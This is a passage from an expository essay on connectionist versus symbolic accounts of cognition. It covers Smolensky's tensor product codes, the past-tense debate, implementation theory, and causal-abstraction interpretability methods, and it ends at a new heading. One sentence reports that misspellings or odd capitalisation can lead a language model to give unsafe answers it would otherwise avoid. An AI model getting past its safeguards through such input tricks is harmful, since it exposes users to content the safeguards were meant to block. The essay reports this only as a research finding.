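Another of Smolensky's models answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. The answers depend on Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance). Many units each represent one combination of changes that the law permits, such as a higher resistance with a lower current and the same voltage, but no part of the network states the law itself. The units change their values hundreds of times as the network settles. Groups of units settle on parts of the answer in nearly the same order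 as a symbolic program would infer them.

Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the circuit network always reaches the answer that the laws of physics require. With less time it makes more mistakes, and with contradictory information it satisfies as many constraints as it can. Ohm's law therefore describes its behaviour under ideal conditions, while the soft constraints describe it under all conditions. The example is limited because the designers built the physics into the connections rather than the network learning it. A symbolic program could also include preferences and a time limit, but someone would have to add them, whereas in the network they follow from the design.

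To explain conscious rule-following, Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, suggested that a network able to process language could store a rule as a pattern of activity. When a situation matched the rule's condition, the network would retrieve the whole pattern, carry out the action and move on to the next rule. With practice, it would form direct connections from problem to answer and produce the answer before it could retrieve the first rule. On this account, a symbolic algorithm closely describes a child reciting the carrying procedure for 47 + 38, but may only roughly describe an adult who sees at once that the answer is 85. Smolensky admitted that nobody could yet build such a network.

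### Limitivism

In his response to the comments on his 1988 paper, Smolensky says that a network implements a symbolic program only if its states, described at a higher level, follow that program exactly and completely. He thinks intuitive processing has a weaker relation to symbolic theories. In this relation, which he calls refinement, the laws of the network entail that the symbolic laws hold approximately in certain circumstances.

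He calls this position limitivist because the approximation becomes exact only in a limit, such as an infinite number of units, unlimited time to settle, or no overlap between the patterns in memory. The name also refers to the limits that the theory of the network sets on where the symbolic description applies. The table compares limitivism with its rivals.

| View | Symbolic account | Network account |
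|---|---|---|
| Eliminative | No scientific standing | Exact for all of cognition |
| Limitivist | Approximately correct | Exact for all of cognition |
| Revisionist | Exact once revised | Exact for the parts of the mind that are networks |
| Implementational | Exact | Exact, but irrelevant to cognitive architecture |

Limitivism matters only if the departures from the rules are large enough to care about. In a comment on Smolensky's paper, the computer scientist David Touretzky gave the example of a thermostat that turns on a furnace whenever the temperature falls below a set point. Its switch bounces for a few milliseconds as it closes, but nobody would give up the rule because of that. Touretzky saw no convincing evidence yet that the departures in language were more important than the bounce. Smolensky replied that one should use the equations for the switch to derive both the rule and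 the conditions in which it fails, such as very rapid changes of temperature. His reply describes well what a limitivist has to do, but it doesn't establish how large the departures are.

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick questioned the demand for exactness, because a network's equations may describe the brain only roughly. In that case both accounts are approximations, and he argued that we should choose the level with the most useful generalisations. This point does not apply to a trained artificial network, whose equations researchers know. But Davies and Khakzar's warning about trivial descriptions does apply, because an exact list of numerical operations does not explain what the network is doing.

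The philosopher Stephen Stich argued that symbols might turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought carried heat. Smolensky answered that the laws of heat survived the loss of caloric, and that physicists could then derive them from the motion of molecules. This answer works only if symbolic laws can likewise be derived from a network's numerical interactions. There is no general reason why those interactions should resemble a program made of concepts, and in 1988 Smolensky could show the resemblance only in small systems.

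### Tensor product representations

Smolensky also had to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand that representations have constituents. He first used an example of Pylyshyn's, subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. The remainder includes hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain, so it represents coffee as it appears in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee would give a somewhat different pattern, without the porcelain. These patterns are similar enough to have similar effects, whereas a classical symbol for coffee is the same in every expression.

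Constituents of this kind do not record relations. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1987) found a level between symbols and neurons plausible, but pointed out that the room network could represent only the properties of a single room. It could not learn, for example, that a butler's pantry lies between the kitchen and the dining room. To represent that, a network has to bind each room to its place in the relation.

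Tensor product representations, which Smolensky published in full in 1990, are a general method of binding. They use one vector for each item, or filler, and another for each position, or role. Take two symbols, Q = (1, 0) and M = (0, 1), and two roles, first = (1, 0) and second = (1, 1). To bind a symbol to a role, one multiplies every number in the symbol's vector by every number in the role's vector. The products form a matrix, written here row by row, and the sign ⊗ stands for this kind of multiplication:

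Q ⊗ first = [[1×1, 1×0], [0×1, 0×0]] = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

M ⊗ second = [[0×1, 0×1], [1×1, 1×1]] = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

The code for "QM" is the sum of the two:

QM = [[1, 0], [1, 1]]

For "MQ", the symbols exchange roles:

MQ = M ⊗ first + Q ⊗ second = [[0, 0], [1, 0]] + [[1, 1], [0, 0]] = [[1, 1], [1, 0]]

Four units can hold either matrix, with one number in each unit. The codes for the two orders differ, whereas simply adding Q and M gives (1, 1) for both.

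To find out which symbol is in the first position, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with the first role and 0 with the second. The vector (1, −1) does this, since 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1 and 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Multiplying the matrix for "QM" by it gives 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1 from the top row and 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0 from the bottom row. The result is (1, 0), which is Q. The vector (0, 1) does the same for the second position and gives (0, 1), which is M. These are weighted sums, so ordinary units can calculate them.

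The general form is

T = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i and T u_j = Σ_i f_i (r_i · u_j) = f_j

where f_i is the filler of role r_i, and u_j is the vector that recovers the filler of role j. The product r_i · u_j is 1 if i and j are the same and 0 otherwise, so every other filler drops out.

Suitable recovery vectors exist only if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If we add a third role, (0, 1), which equals the second role minus the first, "QMQ" and "MQM" have the same matrix, [[1, 1], [1, 1]], so the matrix doesn't determine which string it represents. Longer role vectors solve the problem but require more units. Overlap between roles also matters if a network uses the role vectors themselves for recovery. Multiplying "QM" by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), a mixture of the two symbols. The mixture disappears only when the roles do not overlap, which is one of the limits that limitivism refers to.

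A network can also operate on the matrix without recovering the symbols. To reverse a pair, it replaces each row (a, b) with (a, a − b). The rows of "QM", (1, 0) and (1, 1), become (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are the rows of "MQ". The same step reverses every pair, including pairs of symbols the network has never encountered. Researchers have since looked for tensor products in trained models, and a later section describes the results.

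### Whether the constituents are really there

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, deny that the symbols are present in such a code. Anyone who writes "QM" on paper has written a Q, but the network need not contain the matrices for Q in first position and M in second position, which are steps in our calculation. Their absence is easier to see if the symbols overlap. With M = (1, 1), the code for "QM" becomes [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. The top left unit has an activation of 2, with 1 from each symbol, and only the total acts on the next unit. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that a constituent that is not present cannot cause anything, so it cannot explain why the network is systematic.

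They also appeal to what Hadley describes as a general principle of nomological necessity, which concerns what the laws governing a system guarantee. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, they ask why a mind has to be systematic, not only how it can be. Reversing pairs shows the difficulty. Connecting four units to four others takes 16 weights, and the systematic reversal uses the same four weights for each row and sets the eight weights between rows to 0. Other settings of the weights would reverse "QM" correctly but garble "MQ", and the tensor product code does not rule them out. The code makes a systematic operation simple to build, but something else, such as the training or the design of the connections, has to favour it.

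Hadley adds that if their analysis is correct, probably no existing network would do better. But Aizawa's example of a grammar that generates only aRb suggests that classical systems do not meet this standard either.

van Gelder answers the claim about missing constituents by distinguishing two kinds of compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, one forms a complex expression by putting its parts together unchanged, as in writing. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for producing the whole from the parts and getting the parts back. A standard example from logic is Gödel numbering, which codes expressions as numbers. If Q is 1 and M is 2, we can code a pair as 2 to the power of its first symbol times 3 to the power of its second. Then "QM" is 2¹ × 3² = 18 and "MQ" is 2² × 3¹ = 12. Factorising 18 recovers both symbols, although 18 does not contain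 them as separate parts.

Van Gelder's *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* describes functional compositionality as characteristic of networks and concatenative compositionality as essential to the classical approach. On this view, a network could have compositional representations without implementing a classical system. But the functional condition is weak, because an observer can factorise 18 even if the machine that stores it never uses the factors. If the machine has to factorise before it can reason, a classicist can say that the reasoning is about the recovered symbols and that 18 is only a way of storing them, like the abbreviations of Lormand's clerks. The reversal of pairs is a better case for van Gelder, because it depends on the order of the symbols and follows one general rule, but never recovers the symbols.

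Smolensky's replies rely on the difference between causing and explaining. He compared his constituents to the electrons in an atom. Quantum theory represents the atom by one vector, built from vectors for its electrons, but physicists still explain the atom's behaviour by its electrons. He later held that only activations have causal effects, but that the vectors encode classical trees, the branching structures that linguists use for sentences, and that these trees explain what people can think. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, rejected this as well. He held that a tree's structure can explain something only if the mind contains the tree, and that encoding one is not enough.

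Whether Q is a real constituent of [[1, 0], [1, 1]] depends on the test for constituency. Fodor and McLaughlin require a token of Q to be present whenever the whole is, and its presence to have effects. Van Gelder requires only that a general procedure recovers Q. Smolensky requires Q to be a component of the vector that helps explain what the system does, even if the division into components is only approximate.

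The question of causes is harder to settle because it depends on what counts as a cause. Suppose we add [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] to the matrix for "QM", which gives [[0, 0], [2, 1]], the code for "MM". Any later step that reads the first position will get M instead of Q, while a step that reads only the second position will be unaffected. If a cause is something we can change to change the result, then Q in first position is a cause, even when no unit holds it separately. Fodor and McLaughlin's stricter test requires a separate token, and this intervention cannot show that one exists. The two sides did not reach agreement. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, knew of no major defender of the classical view who had conceded in print that networks explained systematicity in a non-classical way.

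### A nonclassical language of thought

In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2025) instead calls representations language-like if they have parts that work like subjects and predicates, if these parts combine into something like simple sentences, and if those combine into complex ones. He calls a language of thought classical if its representations and computations are digital, as in a computer that processes strings of digits, and nonclassical otherwise. By this definition, a tensor product code could belong to a nonclassical language of thought if its values vary continuously and it can represent whole sentences. Aydede would also count such a code as a language of thought if the system's operations responded to its structure.

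Piccinini argues that the brain rules out the classical version. He proposes that some neural representations mirror part of the structure of natural language, while the neural computations that process them are nondigital and depend on many features besides syntax. He applies this only to human thinking that supports natural language and is supported by it, which is a much smaller part of the mind than Fodor meant to describe.

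Classicists often reply that facts about neurons concern only implementation. Piccinini answers by adding a level that Marr left out, the architecture, which lies between the algorithm and the hardware. It is the organised set of components that process the representations, such as the memory and central processor of a digital computer. A system can follow only the algorithms its architecture can run, so evidence about neurons helps to show which algorithms a brain could be using. Rumelhart and McClelland had similarly told Broadbent that some algorithms suit a given kind of hardware better than others.

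Piccinini does not offer a detailed model of a nonclassical language of thought. He also rejects a popular argument for his side, that brains work in parallel and digital computers do not. He points out that the circuits of a digital computer work in parallel too. He bases his case on evidence about how nervous systems encode information, so it does not establish which algorithms an artificial network has learned.

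## The case that symbols describe the task and not the processing

Smolensky keeps symbolic rules as approximations, but Griffiths and colleagues agree with eliminativists that symbols have no place at the algorithmic level. They disagree with eliminativists about whether we still need symbols to describe the problem that a mind or a language model solves.

### A past tense without a stored rule

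Children learning English often say "came" and "went" correctly at first, then say "comed" and "goed", and later return to the correct forms. In the middle period they can also form the past tense of an invented verb, turning "rick" into "ricked". Many psychologists took this as evidence that children acquire the rule "add -ed". Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), tried to reproduce the pattern with a network that stores no rule. They compared language to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule but is produced by balls of wax pressing against one another.

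Their network has 460 input units for the sound of the stem and 460 output units for the sound of the past tense, with a connection from every input to every output. Each unit stands for a combination of features of three neighbouring sounds. An output unit switches on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

where net is the sum of its weighted inputs, θ is its threshold and T sets how random the unit is. If net exceeds the threshold by 45 and T is 15, p is about 0.95. When a unit is off but should be on, training raises the weights from all active inputs by 1. When it is on but should be off, training lowers them by 1.

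A smaller network with eight inputs and eight outputs shows where "goed" comes from. Each input pattern has one active unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The output keeps the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so 247 becomes 248. Rumelhart and McClelland made one of the 18 possible patterns an exception, so that 147 stays 147. They first trained the network on this exception and one regular pattern, and after 20 rounds it got each output unit right about 90 per cent of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. After 10 rounds it treated 147 as regular, because 17 of the 18 examples pushed the weights that way. After 500 rounds it got nearly everything right, because the connections from units 1 and 4 to output unit 7 had grown strong enough to override the usual swap.

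The full network began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. After 10 rounds of training, Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular. For about the next 20 rounds, the network favoured forms like "comed" for the common irregular verbs, and then recovered. The errors therefore followed a sudden change in the training set, and Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their schedule exaggerated how abruptly a child's vocabulary changes. When they tested the network on 72 regular verbs that were not in its training set, the correct past tense was its only strong response for 48 of them. It also produced "wept" and "clung" for new irregular verbs, and made mistakes such as "typted".

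Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that the past-tense rule only describes the language. In their model, one procedure produces every form, so a child never has to discover a rule or decide which verbs it covers. But Fodor and Pylyshyn allow a classical system to follow rules that it does not explicitly represent. If the small network trains only on regular patterns, it develops a strong connection from input unit 7 to output unit 8, and a classicist could call that connection part of the rule. A clearer difference is that regular and irregular verbs share the same connections, so a verb's sound can affect whether it gets the regular ending, whereas a rule over a variable applies regardless of how the stem sounds.

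McClelland and Patterson argue that a symbolic rule should appear suddenly in a child's speech and apply regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. They report that children instead acquire the regular past tense gradually, and that both sound and meaning affect its use. Defenders of rules reply that people store irregular verbs in a separate memory, which could produce some of these effects. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear which side had won, although the model's main ideas had spread through research on language.

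### When symbolic descriptions mislead

*Letting structure emerge* (McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues, 2010) extended the argument from verbs to cognition in general. It answered an article by a group led by Thomas Griffiths, who in 2025 proposed the division of labour described below. Griffiths's group modelled people as choosing the most probable of several structured hypotheses, such as rival grammars. McClelland and colleagues regard such hypotheses, and the words and concepts in them, as "sometimes helpful but often misleading" approximations.

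Some of McClelland and colleagues' examples concern the units of language. There is almost no "t" in a spoken "softly" but more of one in "swiftly", and "memory" has more than two syllables but fewer than three. A network's patterns vary continuously, so they can represent such differences of degree. For this reason, McClelland and colleagues deny that a network merely implements an idealised linguistic theory.

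A well-known error in babies shows how a symbolic description can misdirect research. After finding a toy several times at place A, babies of eight to ten months still reach for A when they see an experimenter hide it at place B. The traditional explanation is that they lack the belief that objects exist independently of their own actions. Yet babies can make the same error when there is no toy, and the error can disappear if the experimenter changes the baby's posture. A missing belief gives no reason to expect either result. McClelland and colleagues prefer a model in which units represent directions of reaching. Seeing the toy hidden activates the direction of B, but during the delay before the baby reaches, the memory of earlier reaches reactivates the direction of A.

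This is good evidence against one explanation in terms of beliefs, but it is less relevant to arithmetic or logic, where symbols do not come in degrees. On language, McClelland (2015) describes the view that it is often useful to talk as if sentences consisted of symbolic units and rules, as long as we treat this as an approximate notation.

### Caloric or planets

An approximate theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but nobody concludes that his planets did not exist. Scientists did conclude that caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, does not exist. Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, knows of no accepted rule for separating the two kinds of case, so he asks whether the new theory contains anything we could identify with the old object. Copernicus's theory still contains planets, but the modern theory of heat contains moving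 molecules, which are nothing like a fluid.

Stich thinks symbols are like caloric, a fluid once used to explain heat that turned out not to exist. Suppose someone believes that the hippie touched the debutante, then decides that this is false. In a symbolic model, she adds "not" to a stored expression and leaves the rest unchanged. When a network learns the new answer, weights change throughout, and usually no identifiable group of elements represents the touching both before and after. Similarly, learning what an echidna is adds a symbol to a symbolic model, while in a network it slightly shifts many existing weights.

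Smolensky answers that the laws of heat survived after scientists stopped believing in caloric. This analogy supports keeping the laws of a symbolic theory, but not believing in its symbols. His comparison with Newton's mechanics is better, because we still believe in the planets whose motion Newton described.

Symbols are like planets only if something in the network can be identified with them, such as a pattern that stands for the debutante wherever she appears in a sentence. Stich assumed that networks contain nothing of the kind, but his examples concern beliefs stored in the weights. A tensor product code is a pattern of activations during a single run, from which one can recover the item in each position. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks have such codes.

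### Whether a large network has a compact mechanism

Stich expected a precise theory of the network to replace the symbolic one. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that people will find an understandable step-by-step account of large models. They criticise mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its neurons and circuits. They compare AI models to the weather, a complex system with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, and note that meteorologists do not forecast by tracking molecules.

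Their main argument is that an advanced model is probably too complex for a short explanation to capture. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably build a vastly smaller model to do the same. A short explanation may cover typical cases, but much of a model's complexity handles unusual ones. Their AI Frontiers article also cites a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers identified components involved in one task, but these performed less well when the task's format changed slightly.

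The argument from size applies to everything a model does, so it does not rule out a short procedure for a single task. Column addition, for example, can be described in a paragraph, and small devices do carry it out. A model could contain thousands of such procedures, and a complete account of it would then be very long even though each part was simple. Hendrycks and Hiscott also expect higher-level regularities in patterns of activity across many neurons, and they give no reason why those patterns could not be symbols. Their case is therefore stronger against explanations based on single neurons than against symbols.

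### Symbols as a description of the problem

According to Griffiths and colleagues, researchers have often put symbols at the wrong level of analysis. Logic can specify which conclusions follow from which premises, or it can be a hypothesis about the steps a reasoner takes. A person who always draws valid conclusions conforms to logic but may not apply rules of inference to reach them.

Griffiths and colleagues begin with systematicity, productivity and people's ability to learn from few examples, all of which classicists explained by symbols. They argue that neural networks now show all three to a comparable degree. For example, about 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. If networks can behave this way without built-in symbols, the behaviour is no longer good evidence that people think with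 symbols.

Much of their evidence on learning from few examples comes from meta-learning, in which a network practises generalising by training on many small tasks, each with its own examples and test questions. If each task introduces a new category of objects that share a shape but not a colour, the network will come to need only a few examples to sort new kinds of object by shape. The same network would have learned to sort by colour if the correct answers had followed colour, so the preference comes from the tasks and not from the network's design. Researchers have similarly used tasks drawn from formal languages to train a network that learns new formal languages from little data.

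Training data are therefore central to the argument. Griffiths and colleagues discuss only networks that learn from the products of what they call symbolic systems, including natural language, computer code and mathematics, and this training seems critical to the results. They infer that a symbolic system explains what the network has learned to do, while subsymbolic processes explain how the network approximates it.

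In Smolensky's theory, symbolic rules approximate what the network does, so the rules are inaccurate wherever the two differ. Griffiths and colleagues reverse this and treat the network as approximating the symbolic system. If the network wrongly answers 75 to 47 + 38, arithmetic is still the right account of its task, and the account of its processing has to explain the error. They also expect subsymbolic accounts to explain human errors better than symbolic ones do. For instance, knowledge of the world interferes when both people and language models judge whether an argument is valid.

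The argument from training data is weaker than it may seem. Natural language comes from people, and whether people process symbols is itself disputed. If they only approximate a grammar, the sentences in the training data come from an approximation too. Code and formal languages do have explicit rules, but that does not determine which procedure a network learns from them. A defender of the implementational view can reply that the best way to reproduce a symbolic system's output is to acquire the system.

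McClelland and colleagues had raised a different objection to Griffiths's earlier work, arguing that a symbolic description of the task may itself be wrong. If children are not trying to find a grammar, the ideal method for finding one does not explain how they learn to talk.

Griffiths and colleagues concede several gaps between networks and people. Language models learn from trillions of words, whereas a person needs roughly 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on that amount are less impressive. Misspellings or odd capitalisation can also lead a model to give an unsafe answer it would otherwise avoid. They allow that networks might implement traditional symbol systems, though they think the truth probably lies between that and a complete absence of symbols. Their central claim is that anyone who places symbols at the algorithmic level now needs new kinds of evidence, or an account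 of how networks implement those symbols.

### Other evidence for a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, had already collected evidence that makes little use of productivity and systematicity. They describe a language of thought by six properties:

- separate constituents
- roles that stay the same whatever fills them, and fillers that stay the same in any role
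- predicates that apply to arguments, as in "Mary is tall"
- logical operators such as "not" and "or"
- automatic use in inference
- abstract content

A system need not have all six, but if the hypothesis is right, they should tend to occur together, even in perception and in infants.

Some of the evidence comes from visual memory. People can forget an object's colour and still remember its orientation, and they sometimes attach a remembered feature to the wrong object. This makes sense if the mind represents the object and its properties separately. People looking for a picture of a phone in a cup also tend to mistake a picture of an egg in a pan for it, but not a picture of a book on a table, which suggests that they represent "in" separately from the objects it relates.

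Other evidence comes from how people learn invented words, such as "wudsy" for the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models with built-in logical operators and quantifiers like "all" match people's learning of such concepts better than models that compare each object with remembered examples.

These arguments are still inferences from behaviour to mechanism, so a network that reproduced the results would weaken them. Griffiths and colleagues cite language models that appear to learn logical concepts. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues warn that systems with similar performance can have different abilities. Several image classifiers of the time, for example, scored well on standard tests but labelled a circle with a jagged edge as a square. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not claim that there are things networks can never do, and they accept that a network might implement a language of thought.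 Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, rejects their reading of the human evidence and argues that separate constituents, independent roles and logical operators all fit human thinking poorly.

### Symbols inside the network

A network without built-in symbols might also acquire them in training. Griffiths and colleagues cite some of the evidence. Language models develop attention heads that copy an item largely regardless of what it is. Researchers can also take the pattern of activity produced by a few examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and insert it while the model processes other text. The model then performs the task without being told to. Griffiths and colleagues accept that some of these findings can be interpreted as symbol processing, but add that the circuits involved often fail when the input changes slightly.

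R. Thomas McCoy, one of that paper's five authors, is also the first author of *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which he wrote a year later with Smolensky and others. They report that tensor product codes closely approximate the internal vectors of several language models. They conclude that symbolic structure is important for intelligent behaviour, because even networks that are not inherently symbolic learn to use it.

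The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The 2026 paper provides some of the evidence from inside networks that the 2025 paper calls for. It also finds symbolic structure in models working on arithmetic, logic, code and language, which fits the 2025 paper's emphasis on training data from symbolic systems.

Representations belong to Marr's algorithmic level, and the 2025 paper calls those in neural networks subsymbolic. But if a vector records which word fills which role, and editing the role changes the output as expected, then a symbolic description holds at the algorithmic level too, at least approximately. Whether it also holds for the steps a network performs on its representations is a separate question. McCoy and colleagues replace the process that produces a representation with an equation, then let the rest of the original network use the result. A network could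 pass this test and still process its symbol structures in a way no symbolic program describes.

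## What it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

The implementational view holds that a network that thinks implements a classical symbol system, and its rivals deny this or leave it open. To test these claims, researchers need a rule for when a network implements an algorithm. Under the simplest rule, a network implements an algorithm if its states can be mapped to the algorithm's states so that the two change in step. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even a rock meets this condition.

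### Rocks, walls and automata

Putnam's argument concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. One such automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Its states in the seven minutes after noon can be labeled s1 to s7. If A stands for "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B for "s2 or s4 or s6", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, so every rock would implement all of them. The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

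Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened, whereas an implementation must also make the right transitions in circumstances that did not arise. If the weather had been slightly different, the rock might have gone from an A state to one that is neither A nor B. The automaton may also have states that it did not enter in those seven minutes, and the mapping gives them no counterpart in the rock.

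Chalmers then finds that a small repair meets both objections. Suppose the system contains a clock, which moves reliably from state to state, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each combination of clock state and dial setting can stand for a state of the automaton, including states it never enters in practice. If the automaton has inputs, the system must also keep a record of every input so far and give the right outputs. The results are still odd. With a dial and a record of its inputs, a machine that always outputs 0 implements one that works out whether its input is a prime number and then outputs 0 either way.

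Chalmers solves this by using automata whose states have parts. A state of such an automaton is a list, such as [S1, S2, S3], and the rules specify how the next value of each part depends on the current values of the others. A physical system implements the automaton only if a separate region of the system corresponds to each part, and the regions would respond correctly to every combination of values. Rocks and walls fail this test. A system could still pass this test if every region stored a copy of the whole previous state, but with three parts it would triple in size at each step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that his definition wrongly counts this impossible system as an implementation.

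He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict. The requirement is a serious problem for neural networks because the same four units hold both symbols in Smolensky's code for "QM". If regions are sets of units, that network cannot implement an automaton with one part for each symbol. But Chalmers shows that dropping the requirement altogether makes an automaton with parts as easy to implement as one without. A definition that suits networks therefore has to let the parts overlap while still excluding most mappings.

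### Matching the steps as well as the answers

The two machines that always output 0 illustrate a distinction that Pylyshyn made central to cognitive science. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also compute those outputs by the same steps. The implementational view requires strong equivalence because, on that view, the program is the theory of how people think.

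In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn describes a calculator that adds large numbers as quickly as small ones but takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one. It is especially fast at finding the logarithm of 1. Explaining these differences requires describing the calculator's method, including whether it computes an answer or looks it up.

Processing times are only indirect evidence of which algorithm a system uses, since different algorithms can produce the same timings. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that neither processing times nor people's reports of their own thinking can favour one computational model over another unless the model's states correspond to types of brain state. In an artificial network, researchers can look for this correspondence directly and change the states to see what effect they have.

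### Causal abstraction in a small network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn Chalmers's idea into a definition that researchers can apply to networks. They describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides one of these rules, for example by fixing a variable at 1. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two agree about the effects of corresponding interventions:

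τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network and H is the algorithm. L_i is the network under intervention i, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Run gives the values of all the variables after the model has run, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and translating the result therefore gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it. In the simplest case, which Geiger and colleagues call constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of units in the network.

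Their example is a task that psychologists use to test abstract thinking in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. For instance, two squares and two circles are alike, because both pairs show sameness. A square with a circle and a star with a cross are also alike, because both pairs show difference. The obvious algorithm has three steps:

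1. Set B1 to 1 if the first two objects match, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set B2 in the same way for the last two objects.
3. Answer "alike" if B1 equals B2.

The network receives four numbers, x1 to x4, which are 0 or 1 and stand for the objects. ReLU is the function that replaces negative sums with zero. The first layer has four units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

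Let a = h1 + h2 and b = h3 + h4, which are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs. The second layer and the output are

k1 = ReLU(a − b), k2 = ReLU(b − a), k3 = a, k4 = b

y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99 k3 − 0.99 k4)

An output of 0 means "alike", and a positive output means "not alike". The variable B1 corresponds to units h1 and h2 together and is 1 when they are equal. B2 corresponds to h3 and h4 in the same way. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

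The table shows three ordinary runs and one intervention.

| Run | h1 to h4 | k1 to k4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | alike |
| Input 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | alike |
| Input 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | not alike |
| Input 1, 0, 0, 1, with h1 and h2 copied from the second run | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | not alike |

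In the first run both pairs differ, so B1 and B2 are 0. In the second run both pairs match, so B1 and B2 are 1. Copying h1 and h2 from the second run into the first should change B1 to 1 and leave B2 at 0, and the algorithm then gives "not alike". The network also gives "not alike" after the copy, although it answered "alike" in both original runs. The copied units therefore carry the result for the first pair, not the final answer.

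This is called an interchange intervention: we give a variable the value it has on another input. It is activation patching in which we compare the result with an algorithm's prediction. The network and the algorithm agree only for values that some input produces. If we set both h1 and h2 to 1, which never happens in an ordinary run, the units are equal, so the algorithm treats the first pair as matching. If the second pair doesn't match, the algorithm gives "not alike", but the network answers "alike".

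### Why trained networks need new coordinates

The designers of this network gave each variable its own units. Training rarely does this, because it tends to produce distributed codes. In 2024, Atticus Geiger and colleagues studied a network that had learned the same task from examples. They found no sets of units that matched B1 and B2, but found a match after rotating the space of unit activations.

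A small example shows why rotation helps. Suppose a network stores two variables, B1 and B2, in two units that hold p = B1 − B2 and q = B1 + B2. On one input, B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so the units hold (1, 1). On another, B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, so they hold (−1, 1). We want to give the first run the second run's value of B1 without changing B2. Both variables would then be 0, and the units would hold (0, 0). Copying p from the second run gives (−1, 1), which changes both variables, and copying q changes nothing.

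The solution is to describe the same state with different coordinates, (p + q)/2 and (q − p)/2, which equal B1 and B2. The two states become (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the first coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (0, 0), which converts back to p = 0 and q = 0, as required. Apart from a change of scale, this is a rotation by 45 degrees. Geiger and colleagues call such a change of coordinates a translation, and say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after a suitable translation. This lets different parts of the algorithm share units, which Chalmers's definition did not allow.

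In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method from the 2024 work, finds one by training. The researcher proposes an algorithm, chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable will get. The computer then takes pairs of inputs, a base and a source, and calculates what the algorithm would output for the base if one variable had its value from the source. It performs the corresponding intervention on the network:

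h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

where h is the layer's vector of activations and φ is the rotation. The network continues from h′ and produces an output. If the output differs from the algorithm's, the training procedure adjusts φ slightly to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The researcher scores the final rotation on new pairs of inputs by measuring interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives about 50 per cent, so a score has to be well above that to be evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

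### Any algorithm on any network

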